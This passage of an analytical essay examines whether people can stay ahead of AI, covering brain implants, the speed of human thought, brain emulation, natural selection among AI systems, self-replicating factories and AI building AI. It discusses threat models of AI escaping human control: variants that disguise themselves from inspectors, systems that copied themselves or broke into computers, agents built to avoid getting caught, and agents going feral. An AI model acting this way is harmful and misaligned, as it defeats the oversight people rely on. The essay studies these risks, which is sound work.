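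The researchers supplied the sentences for these tests. At home T15 said what he liked, at an average of 56 words per minute, and rated each sentence himself. He marked 53 percent of 183,060 sentences as completely correct, fixed another 13 percent, and called 26 percent mostly correct. The remaining 8 percent or so were wrong. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words, and even a decoder that gets 96.5 percent of words right would get every word right in only about two-thirds of sentences that long. Earlier, weaker versions of the decoder also produced many of the home sentences.

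The system worked well enough for T15 to keep a full-time job and to use it for more than 3,800 hours. But his results may not carry over to others, because he could still make some sound and move his face when the trial began. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* also lists a participant who had long been unable to speak or move and depended on a ventilator. For that person, 22 percent of words came out wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 48 percent were wrong in the best session with an unrestricted one.

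Implants also let people move a cursor. T15 does this by imagining that he is moving his hand, and he reached 2.9 bits per second in a test of picking squares from a grid. Neuralink claims that several of its participants have reached 8 to 10, which it says is what an able-bodied person averages with a mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, however, ordinary mouse users scored 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, and people using a device worn outside the head scored under 0.5. The tests differ, so Neuralink's 10 isn't necessarily twice as good as the mouse users' 5. If the company's figures are right, its best users can control a cursor about as well as people with working hands.

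### The implant companies at the end of 2026

Very few people have had implants of this kind. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* found 15 studies of implants inside the cortex, covering 29 cases in total.

Neuralink alone has since implanted about as many people. It counted 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 in November, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. Musk had predicted in 2024 that about a thousand people would have the implant by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind a manufacturer normally needs before it can ask to sell a device. The FDA has not approved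 the implant itself.

Durability was an early problem. Weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation in 2024, some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain. Engineers rewrote the software to restore his control of the cursor. Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious harm. It also says participants type at up to 40 words per minute by imagining the movements of ten fingers. Unlike the results for T15, these claims have not been peer reviewed.

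Synchron implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons push a mesh tube of electrodes up through a vein in the neck until it lies in a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. In a peer-reviewed trial of four Australians, published in 2023, the device caused no serious harm over a year. The company had implanted it in ten people by late 2025. Electrodes in a blood vessel pick up a blurrier signal, so the device mostly gives users clicks and simple choices. Neuralink says its pivotal trial is the first in the United States for an implantable interface, which would mean that Synchron had not yet begun the pivotal trial it was planning.

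Paradromics, a Texas company, began human trials in 2026 with a wireless implant that records from single neurons and is meant to restore speech. In October the FDA allowed it to recruit participants nationwide. The trial is an early feasibility study, which usually starts with fewer than ten people.

China already has an implant on sale. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* reports that it helps people with impaired movement control a robotic glove. The government has named brain-computer interfaces one of six "industries of the future" and wants to get products to market quickly. Helping someone close a hand takes far less information than decoding speech, so China's lead in sales doesn't show that its implants transfer information faster.

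All these programs aim to restore abilities that patients have lost, and communicating at 56 words per minute is life-changing for someone who cannot speak. Musk's larger plan requires an implant that gives healthy people new abilities.

### Sending information into the brain

Every implant in the table only sends information out of the brain. To merge with a machine, a person would also have to take information in, which is much harder. A decoder can learn from thousands of examples in which the researchers know what the user was trying to say, and a language model can correct its mistakes. To write into the brain, engineers have to know which neurons to activate, and one electrode usually activates many neighboring neurons with different functions. No one knows which pattern of activity would make a person suddenly know the contents of a report.

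Devices for the senses work better because the nerves leading into the brain have a simpler layout. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into pulses beside the auditory nerve, whose fibers are arranged by pitch. Users' brains learn to interpret the pulses over several months. Users can then often follow speech, though most still hear music poorly.

Restoring vision has been harder. In a trial published in 2025, an implant under the retina improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 patients tested a year later, and many could read letters again. That result makes Zheng and Meister's 2024 assessment look too gloomy. They wrote that decades of work on retinal implants had failed, that all the patients were still legally blind, and that the main companies had closed and left their hardware in people's eyes. Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, skips the eye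 and stimulates the visual cortex. According to Clubic, the company has tested it only in monkeys.

Even perfect versions of these devices would only restore sight and hearing, which most people already have. Some enthusiasts hope an implant could instead load a skill directly into the brain, but Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, and would not fit anyone else's. Electrical stimulation may still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether implants could ever write factual knowledge into the brain, which would matter more than physical skills in a contest with AI.

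### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that people think about as slowly as they type, while Musk assumes that they think much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

Psychologists have made such measurements since the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how William Hick varied the number of choices in a reaction task. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices, as it would if people processed information at a fixed rate.

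Zheng and Meister's main example is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A choice among 26 equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't affect the text.

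To test whether hands are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube, puts on the blindfold and turns the faces from memory. There are about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits per second, with very little movement. Solvers also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If hand speed were the limit, studying should take much less time than turning.

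Somewhere between 5 and 50 bits per second is a fairer summary than the 10 in the paper's title. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 for memorizing strings of ones and zeros to 30–50 for recognizing objects. It lists speech at 39, but the method used for typing gives only 13 for speech. The study behind the higher figure predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas a listener uses the whole conversation and so finds each word less surprising.

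Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection would matter a great deal for controlling a robot body but matters less for Musk's plan, because reading a report and deciding what to do about it are conscious tasks.

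Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Better decoders may eventually settle the question. The cube solvers are some evidence against such a stream, since they had every reason to use it while they studied the cube.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, who has a commercial interest because he runs the implant company Paradromics, defends fast implants even if thought is slow. He argues that a device may need to record a lot of data to extract a little, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a license plate. He also argues that people want to see the Grand Canyon, which is a richer experience than reading about it. Both arguments are convincing reasons to build better implants for patients,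 but neither suggests that an implant would help anyone think faster. Angle even writes that, for tasks alone, the best implants already carry enough data for people to abandon their bodies.

### Comparing an implant with a data link

The table below compares four ways of sending a 100,000-word book, to show how much a better implant would narrow the gap between people and machines. The comparison uses one bit of information per character for all four, as Zheng and Meister do for typing. The data link is a typical American home connection, which The New York Times put at 262 million raw bits per second. Ordinary computer text takes 8 raw bits per character, and the average word takes six characters including the space, so the link sends about 5.5 million words a second.

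| | Words per minute | Bits of information per second | Time to send the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| T15's implant at home | 56 | 4.7 | 30 hours |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 | 14 hours |
| Speech | 160 | 13 | 10 hours |
| Home internet connection | 330 million | 27 million | 0.02 seconds |

The data link is almost 6 million times faster than T15's implant, and would be 2 million times faster than an implant that matched the speed of speech. If people can really handle 50 bits per second and an implant let them use it all, the data link would still be more than 500,000 times faster. The links between chips in a data center are thousands of times faster than the data link.

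This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because an AI model that has received a book still has to process it, which takes perhaps several seconds to a minute for 100,000 words. But a person needs about seven hours to read that much. If the limit is in the brain, an implant that delivered the text directly would not shorten that time much, and the software reviewers would still have fallen behind.

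People can still set goals over a slow connection. Zheng and Meister note that a paralyzed person could direct a robot with a few words if the robot predicted what she wanted and filled in the rest. But the more a machine fills in, the more the outcome depends on its guesses. T15's decoder already does this in a small way when it chooses the most likely word. If it guesses wrong, he can see the mistake at once. If an AI system filled in a thousand details of a city budget, its user would find it much harder to notice choices she would have rejected.

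An implant that added new capacity for thought would do more than carry messages. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would shrink if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second. A device that made this possible would give Musk what he wants. But no one knows why people can follow only one train of thought at a time, so no one knows what such a device would have to change. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told the magazine that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

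### Copying the whole brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the limit by replacing a person's living brain with a computer model of it. If the model ran a thousand times faster than the original, as Moravec imagined, 10 bits per second would become 10,000. This would be the most complete merger possible, since the person would run on the same kind of hardware as AI.

To map which neurons connect to which in a brain, researchers cut the brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the tracing.

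| | Neurons | Connections | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Several thousand | Whole nervous system, 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Whole brain, 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Hundreds of billions | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 2025 |
| Human | About 10¹¹ | About 10¹⁴ | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 2024 |

A human brain has about two million times as many connections as a fly's. The images of the human cubic millimeter took up 1,400 terabytes, so at the same resolution a whole brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters would need about 2 billion terabytes. The finished description would be far smaller. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every connection would take about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

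Simulations have made progress too. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts became active, as in a real fly. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's other predictions about feeding and grooming. In 2025 another team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons. They built it from data on typical mouse cells, so it had no particular mouse's memories.

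A wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the roundworm's map for 40 years and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A wiring map comes from dead tissue and shows the size of a connection better than its strength. It mostly misses the chemicals that spread between neurons and change how whole circuits behave. It also doesn't show how connections change with experience. An emulation without those changes would keep old memories but be unable to form new ones.

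Checking an emulation would also be difficult. A researcher can compare a simulated fly with a real one, but a person's friends would have to judge whether the copy was her. A language model trained on her letters and recordings might also convince them, without containing anything like her brain. To tell the two apart, researchers would need detailed recordings of her living brain for comparison, but current implants record only a few hundred neurons, or at most a few thousand.

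Human emulation is therefore much further from completion than machine intelligence, which already matches experts at some kinds of research mathematics. If anyone does achieve emulation, AI systems will probably have done much of the work. People would then have to remain in control of very capable machines until human brains could be copied, so emulation is a poor plan for staying ahead of those machines.

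Whether an emulated person would count as human depends on why someone asks. Moravec thought of transferred minds as people who had survived. A biologist would not place them in *Homo sapiens*, because they would have no cells or biological parents. In practice they would resemble other software, since they would need chips and electricity, could be copied in minutes and would have no use for farmland. There is also no clear point where a person becomes a machine. T15 is plainly human with 256 electrodes in his brain, and Moravec's imagined surgeon replaces only about a hundred neurons at a time.

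Dominance depends on whose wishes prevail. If everyone had an emulation that shared their aims, and these emulations ran the world, human wishes would still prevail even though the brains were artificial. But emulation might be available to only a few people, or employers might copy only a few. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expected most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Everyone else would then be like Stonier's people without computers, facing rivals with human memories and outlooks who could think far faster. Emulated officials running at a thousand times normal speed would have the equivalent of eleven months to work on a plan while a living voter slept for eight hours.

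## Whether machines could reproduce and be favoured by selection

Gould objected in 1982 that computers do not breed. That is still true of hardware, but the claim is harder to defend for software, which a computer can copy in minutes.

Premise 4 claims both that natural selection will favor machines and that machines will come to reproduce and improve without people. Either claim could be true without the other. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years without losing control of them, and a machine that always copied itself perfectly would reproduce but never evolve.

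### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions refers to genes or even life. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three. He points out that the second condition does not strictly require copying, since a company that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses its old designs, data and methods.

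Software agents, AI models equipped to carry out tasks by themselves, provide the clearest examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a changed version, tests that version on programming problems and keeps it if it does well. *DarwinX* (2026) applies selection to harnesses, the software around models. It also describes how the same agent can get different scores on the same tasks, so some variants survive by luck, as some organisms do. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) traces the general method back to the computer scientist John Holland, whose genetic algorithms used mutation, recombination and selection to improve solutions.

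| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction | Who controls the copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Many designs and fine-tunes | Weights, data and training methods | Some have many descendants, most have none | Developers and users |
| Software agents | Different instructions, tools, memories and code | Copied files | Test scores and users' choices | People, or a program that people set up |
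| Robots | Different makes and models | Blueprints and software | Sales | Manufacturers and buyers |

All three kinds of machine meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do many harmless things. Hendrycks himself uses web browsers as an example. Chrome spread, its rivals imitated it, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. The conditions guarantee that some traits will spread at the expense of others, but which ones spread depends on what helps a machine get copied.

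### How quickly an advantage spreads

Suppose that one machine in 1,000 belongs to a variant that makes 10 percent more copies of itself in each generation than the others do. After n generations, the number of variants for each ordinary machine is:

ratio = (1 / 999) × 1.1ⁿ

The variant makes up half the population when this ratio reaches 1:

n = log 999 / log 1.1 ≈ 72 generations

Hardly anyone would notice the variant for a long time, because it makes up only 1 percent of the population after 24 generations and 9 percent after 48. It then reaches about half after 72 generations and 90 percent after 96.

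Suppose people find and remove a share d of the variants in each generation before they can copy themselves. The variant's relative growth then falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − d), and its advantage disappears when d reaches 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

| Variants removed each generation | Growth relative to ordinary machines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.10 | Half the population after about 72 generations |
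| 5% | × 1.045 | Half the population after about 157 generations |
| 9.1% | × 1.00 | Remains at 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | × 0.88 | Its share halves about every five generations |

A modest but steady effort is therefore enough to cancel a considerable advantage, as long as people can recognize the variant, want to remove it, and have enough time. Seventy-two generations take 36 years if each generation is a new model released every six months, but three days if each is an agent rewriting itself every hour.

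### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's conclusion is that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. His reasoning has five steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition will push companies and armies to adopt whichever agents work best, to give them broader goals and to check them less.
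3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
4. The circumstances that make altruism pay in nature will not lead AI agents to be altruistic toward people.
5. The agents that spread most will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of their future.

For the second step, Hendrycks imagines a company whose staff check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake to save money. The software company that He and colleagues studied had also cut back on checking by 2026, but because its reviewers ran out of time. Hendrycks also imagines two agents, one told "don't break the law" and the other told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can and a few more things, so he expects it to earn more and spread further.

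One of his examples for the third step is the male lion, which often kills cubs fathered by other males because their mother will then mate with him sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon die out. Similarly, an AI agent so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance will tend to last longer than one that is easy to switch off, even if neither has a goal of surviving.

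Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, provides direct evidence that selection can have this effect on programs. Short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. The first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved, which lacked the code for copying and used a neighbor's instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites, though Ray had designed neither type.

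The fourth step concerns the exceptions: animals often help relatives, which share their genes, and unrelated animals that are likely to return the favor. Neither gives people much protection. AI agents would resemble one another far more than they resembled us, and they would have less reason to trade favors with people once people had little to offer, which is also the weak point of Kemeny's partnership.

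The first step is sound, and the fourth is plausible if machines become self-sufficient. The evidence for the second is mixed. Hendrycks notes that developers gave up the readable rules of older programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for systems that perform better but that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will give up obedience, which for most customers is a large part of performance. The third step has attracted the most criticism, since lions and Tierra's parasites evolved without anyone choosing which would breed.

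### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding often enough to cancel whatever advantage biting people gave.

The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of moving between two meanings of natural selection. His first step uses a broad meaning that includes breeding by people. His third needs a narrower one, blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction and feral once people lose that control. AI systems are still domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. (Domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could do the equivalent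 with AI.)

One objection is that the breeders are competing companies and armies, which may select for dangerous traits without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers cared about safety, regulators set standards and courts awarded damages. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, led to costly settlements that helped to bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because a reactor has a fairly short list of ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, and a general-purpose AI system has no such list. They also concede that engineers understand reactors better than AI systems. But they add that farmers bred animals for millennia without knowing about DNA, although plant breeding occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

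The comparison with airlines works for faults that harm the customer, since neither passengers nor airlines want a crash. It works less well for Hendrycks's agent that breaks the law without getting caught, because the agent's owner profits while other people are harmed. The owner would have no reason to remove that variant and might well buy more copies. Selection by people protects people in general only if those who select are harmed by their own bad choices, or if a government penalises them for those choices.

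*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, raises a different objection. It makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, but it argues that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. A machine could also be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus has no intelligence and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

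They also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that, in the earlier example, inspectors remove 20 percent of the fast-copying variants in each generation, so that the variant is dying out. But one machine in a million copies itself just as fast and also looks ordinary, so inspectors catch only 5 percent of its kind. These disguised machines grow by 4.5 percent per generation relative to ordinary ones and make up half the population after about 314 generations. The inspectors would still report success, because the variants they could recognize would have almost disappeared.

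Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not bring a desire for power with it. It is weaker evidence that more capable agents will stay controllable, because a chess program can only choose moves, however good it gets. An agent that can send email and spend money has far more ways to use its ability.

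Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI has anything like a single breeder, because anyone can download an open model and change it, and while one company selects for docility, another may select for keeping users hooked. Boudry answers that dogs never had a central breeding program either. Thousands of owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks the same variety makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. He does expect some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. The closest precedent he finds is computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a catastrophe. He adds that parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction.

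Boudry himself notes one exception, that people helped to exterminate many large animals. This case matters most for a question about dominance because it is the one in which the newcomer was more intelligent. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI as well as with people. That is reasonable if the obedient systems are at least as capable and people can tell which systems are obedient.

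The two sides differ mainly about how close AI is to reproducing outside human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, and another in which they broke into other computers to copy themselves. They accept that none of this is yet evolution. A copy of a large model also needs expensive chips to run on, and their owner is likely to notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill.

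Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a more exact way to judge. They would check whether a system can:

- start new copies of itself;
- pass on its instructions, memories or code;
- change what it passes on;
- face some pressure that favors certain versions, such as test scores or sales;
- act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

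Some agents in 2026 have most of these abilities to a degree. Coding agents keep notes, rewrite their own tools, use the internet and start helper agents. But the helpers normally stop when the task is done, and a person or company pays for the computing. An agent that could earn enough to rent its own computers would have overcome the main obstacle to going feral.

### Machines that direct their own evolution

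Boudry and Friederich add that even machines that escaped human control need not evolve blindly. An intelligent machine could plan its own improvements, as an engineer does, and would have little reason to leave them to chance.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of blind and directed evolution in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses one of two actions, A or B. Chance decides in every generation which action works, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If A works with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose A. (If they all chose A, the lineage would die out the first time A failed.) When a share f choose A instead, the lineage loses some of its growth:

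lost growth = p log (p / f) + (1 − p) log [(1 − p) / (1 − f)]

If A works 70 percent of the time but only half the lineage chooses it, the loss is 0.082 using natural logarithms. The lineage therefore grows about 8 percent less in a typical generation than a perfectly adapted one.

Lo and Zhao then ask how fast a population can get rid of this loss after its environment changes. With natural selection alone, individuals that already behave correctly have to spread through the population, which takes longer the rarer they are. In the earlier example, a variant that started as one machine in a million would need about 145 generations to reach half the population, twice as long as one that started as one in a thousand. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the population doesn't depend on rare individuals that were right from the start. Evolution is fastest when each individual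 also makes several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best, provided that learning works well enough. Making more variants always helps, but with diminishing returns, and in the most favorable case 100 variants add about twice as much speed as 10.

The test is the weak point, because if it measures the wrong thing, making more variants leads the machines to the wrong behavior sooner, even as their scores improve. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, since it acts on what actually happens rather than on scores, but it may be slow. It also favours whatever helps the machines multiply, which need not be what their makers wanted. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that a self-directed machine would not have to become selfish as lions did, but a badly chosen test could still make machines lose the sympathy for people that de Garis expected random changes to wear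 away.

### People and machines as one unit

Hendrycks and his critics all treat people and machines as separate populations. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether the two might evolve as one, as separate organisms have before. The mitochondria that supply energy to our cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another microbe about two billion years ago. The bacteria and their host came to reproduce together, and selection then acted on the pair.

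Relying heavily on AI does not by itself make people and AI a single unit of selection. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on the way they are organized, so that selection could favor some combinations over others. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey imagined that this might happen if parents' devices passed copies of their AI to their children's devices, so that a family's AI was inherited along with its genes.

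Nothing much like this happens now. A child may use the same AI system as her parents, but so do millions of strangers, and the company will probably replace it within a year or two. Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats this as a separate route, in which a central AI shapes people without reproducing alongside them. Selection on families would also be very slow. If a human generation is 27 years, a combination with a 10 percent advantage would take over 1,900 years to spread from one family in 1,000 to half of all families. Companies and countries also consist of people and machines, and they change much faster, but they copy one another so freely that it is hard to tell which descended from which.

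The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee uses a looser idea of joint evolution in *The Coevolution* (2020). He argues that engineers flatter themselves when they think they design software from the top down. They mostly alter and recombine what already exists, so he sees them as closer to a source of mutations, and their tools shape what they think of making. If Lee is right, the breeder in Boudry and Friederich's account is less independent than he seems. When a company relies on its current AI to write and test the next one, that AI is helping to do the breeding.

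Joint evolution would not guarantee people an equal place in the result. Mitochondria, for example, have been very successful, but they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. Joint evolution also would not make people and machines a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still lack the organization needed to be a cognitive one. An ant colony, for example, reproduces as a unit, but few people think it has one stream of thought.

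### How a machine could copy itself

A program can copy itself only onto a computer that somebody has built. To reproduce without people, machines would have to make hardware too.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine could, in principle, copy itself. Skeptics had argued that it would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 study on self-replicating factories, describes von Neumann's imaginary machine, which is surrounded by spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones as the tape directs. When the second machine is complete, the first copies the tape, puts the copy into the new machine and switches it on.

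The tape describes the machine but does not have to describe itself, because the machine can copy the tape without interpreting it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions to follow and as a text to copy. Von Neumann proved that a simplified version of the scheme works on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states. He barely addressed whether a line of such machines could improve over time.

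His machine is supplied with its parts. The NASA team pointed out that reproduction becomes trivial if the supplied parts are complex enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. The team therefore asked how much a system can provide of what it needs, including materials, parts and methods of assembly. They called this closure. A RepRap, a 3D printer that hobbyists developed in the 2000s, can print roughly half its own parts, not counting screws. It can't make its motors or chips, and a person has to assemble it.

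The team's design was far more ambitious. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build a complete copy of itself in a target time of one year. The designers wanted the factory to make everything it needed, but thought the first versions might make a little over 90 percent of their own mass and import the rest. The imports, which engineers call "vitamins", would mostly be light parts that are hard to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings.

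Even a small gap in closure matters when a population grows exponentially. If every factory made one copy a year, a single seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years, with a total mass of 102,400 tons. The imports needed for each copy are:

imports = (1 − closure) × mass of the factory

At 90 percent closure, each new factory needs 10 tons from Earth, so 1,023 of them need 10,230 tons. At 96 percent, they need 4,092 tons. Whoever supplied the chips could stop the growth by refusing to send more. The factories could avoid this only by making chips themselves, but chip-making machines also have parts, some of which the factories would not yet be able to make. The team proposed repeatedly adding machines to make the missing parts until nothing was missing.

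Chips have become much harder to make since 1980. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. One of these machines weighs about 150 tons or more, compared with 100 tons for NASA's entire seed factory, and has around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A chip plant also needs many other kinds of equipment and extremely pure chemicals, and no one knows how to fit all this into 100 tons.

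### Doing without human labor on Earth

The world economy already makes every part of every machine it uses, so it has complete closure in materials and parts. It lacks closure in labor, because people do some of the work at nearly every stage. Machines on Earth could become self-sufficient by taking over those jobs one at a time in existing factories, so nobody would have to design a machine that builds itself and fits within 100 tons.

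| | What machines already do | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Move silicon wafers around the plant and run most of the steps | Installing and repairing equipment, making its parts |
| Electricity | Balance the grid and control power stations | Building power stations, repairing lines after storms |
| Mining | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Maintenance, exploration, most work at small mines |
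| Robots | Weld, machine and assemble parts, including parts for robots | Fixing breakdowns, handling soft or unfamiliar objects |

The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to build robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time with nobody in the factory. But the parts come from suppliers that employ people, and a person eventually has to come in to make repairs. Most of the jobs that still need people involve repair, construction and improvisation in places that weren't designed for robots.

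This makes them hard to automate today, when robots still struggle with simulated housework. It also means the gaps might close at around the same time, because a robot that could replace a worn bearing in an unfamiliar machine could probably do so in a mine, a power station or a chip plant. Progress toward self-sufficiency could therefore look slow for years and then speed up, whereas a lunar factory would need separate solutions for making chips, bearings and chemicals.

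Until then, people can still withhold their labor. How quickly a strike would stop the machines depends on the job. Computer chips last for years, so a strike at the chip plants would mainly prevent growth. A strike by the crews who repair power lines would disrupt the machines after the next big storm. But people who want the machines to stop would have to persuade others to strike, including those whose wages depend on keeping the machines running.

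### AI's part in building AI

AI has come closer to designing itself without people than to mining or making repairs without them. Anthropic (June 2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company later said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August (Anthropic, September 2026). OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

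These are the companies' own figures, and both companies have products to sell. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work the models led, and people still supervised that work. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

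Even if the figures are accurate, they don't translate directly into speed. Suppose that AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then go only 1.35 times as fast:

speedup = 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

At 80 percent the same formula gives a factor of five, and at 95 percent a factor of twenty. The share left for people sets the limit, as with Licklider's clerical work. If AI went from doing nearly all the research to doing all of it, that last step would matter more than all the earlier ones, at least until experiments and computing power became the bottleneck.

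How well AI could work without people is less clear. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 agents had worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, the agents found a proposed solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it in a form a computer could check. This is strong evidence that agents can search on a large scale and build on one another's results when a computer can recognize a correct answer. But it doesn't show that they can do open-ended research, where the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short.

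Self-improvement may also stall. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most systems that try to improve themselves level off quickly. This may be because a system finds the easy improvements first and cannot reliably judge the harder ones. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who asked *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* in September 2026, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Lo and Zhao, by contrast, point to AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the results, as a sign that AI systems are getting better at improving the process of improvement. Such an agent changes the software around a model. To train a more capable model, it would also need a great many chips, and it would depend on people for those as much as any other program does.

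## Whether people could hold their own in economic competition

Premise 5 is that competition moves resources and control to machines. This could begin while people still make the chips and repair the power lines, because machines don't have to be self-sufficient to take over people's work. Economists often compare the prospect to what happened to horses. In 1983 Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as farm horses had when tractors were introduced.

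### The comparison with horses

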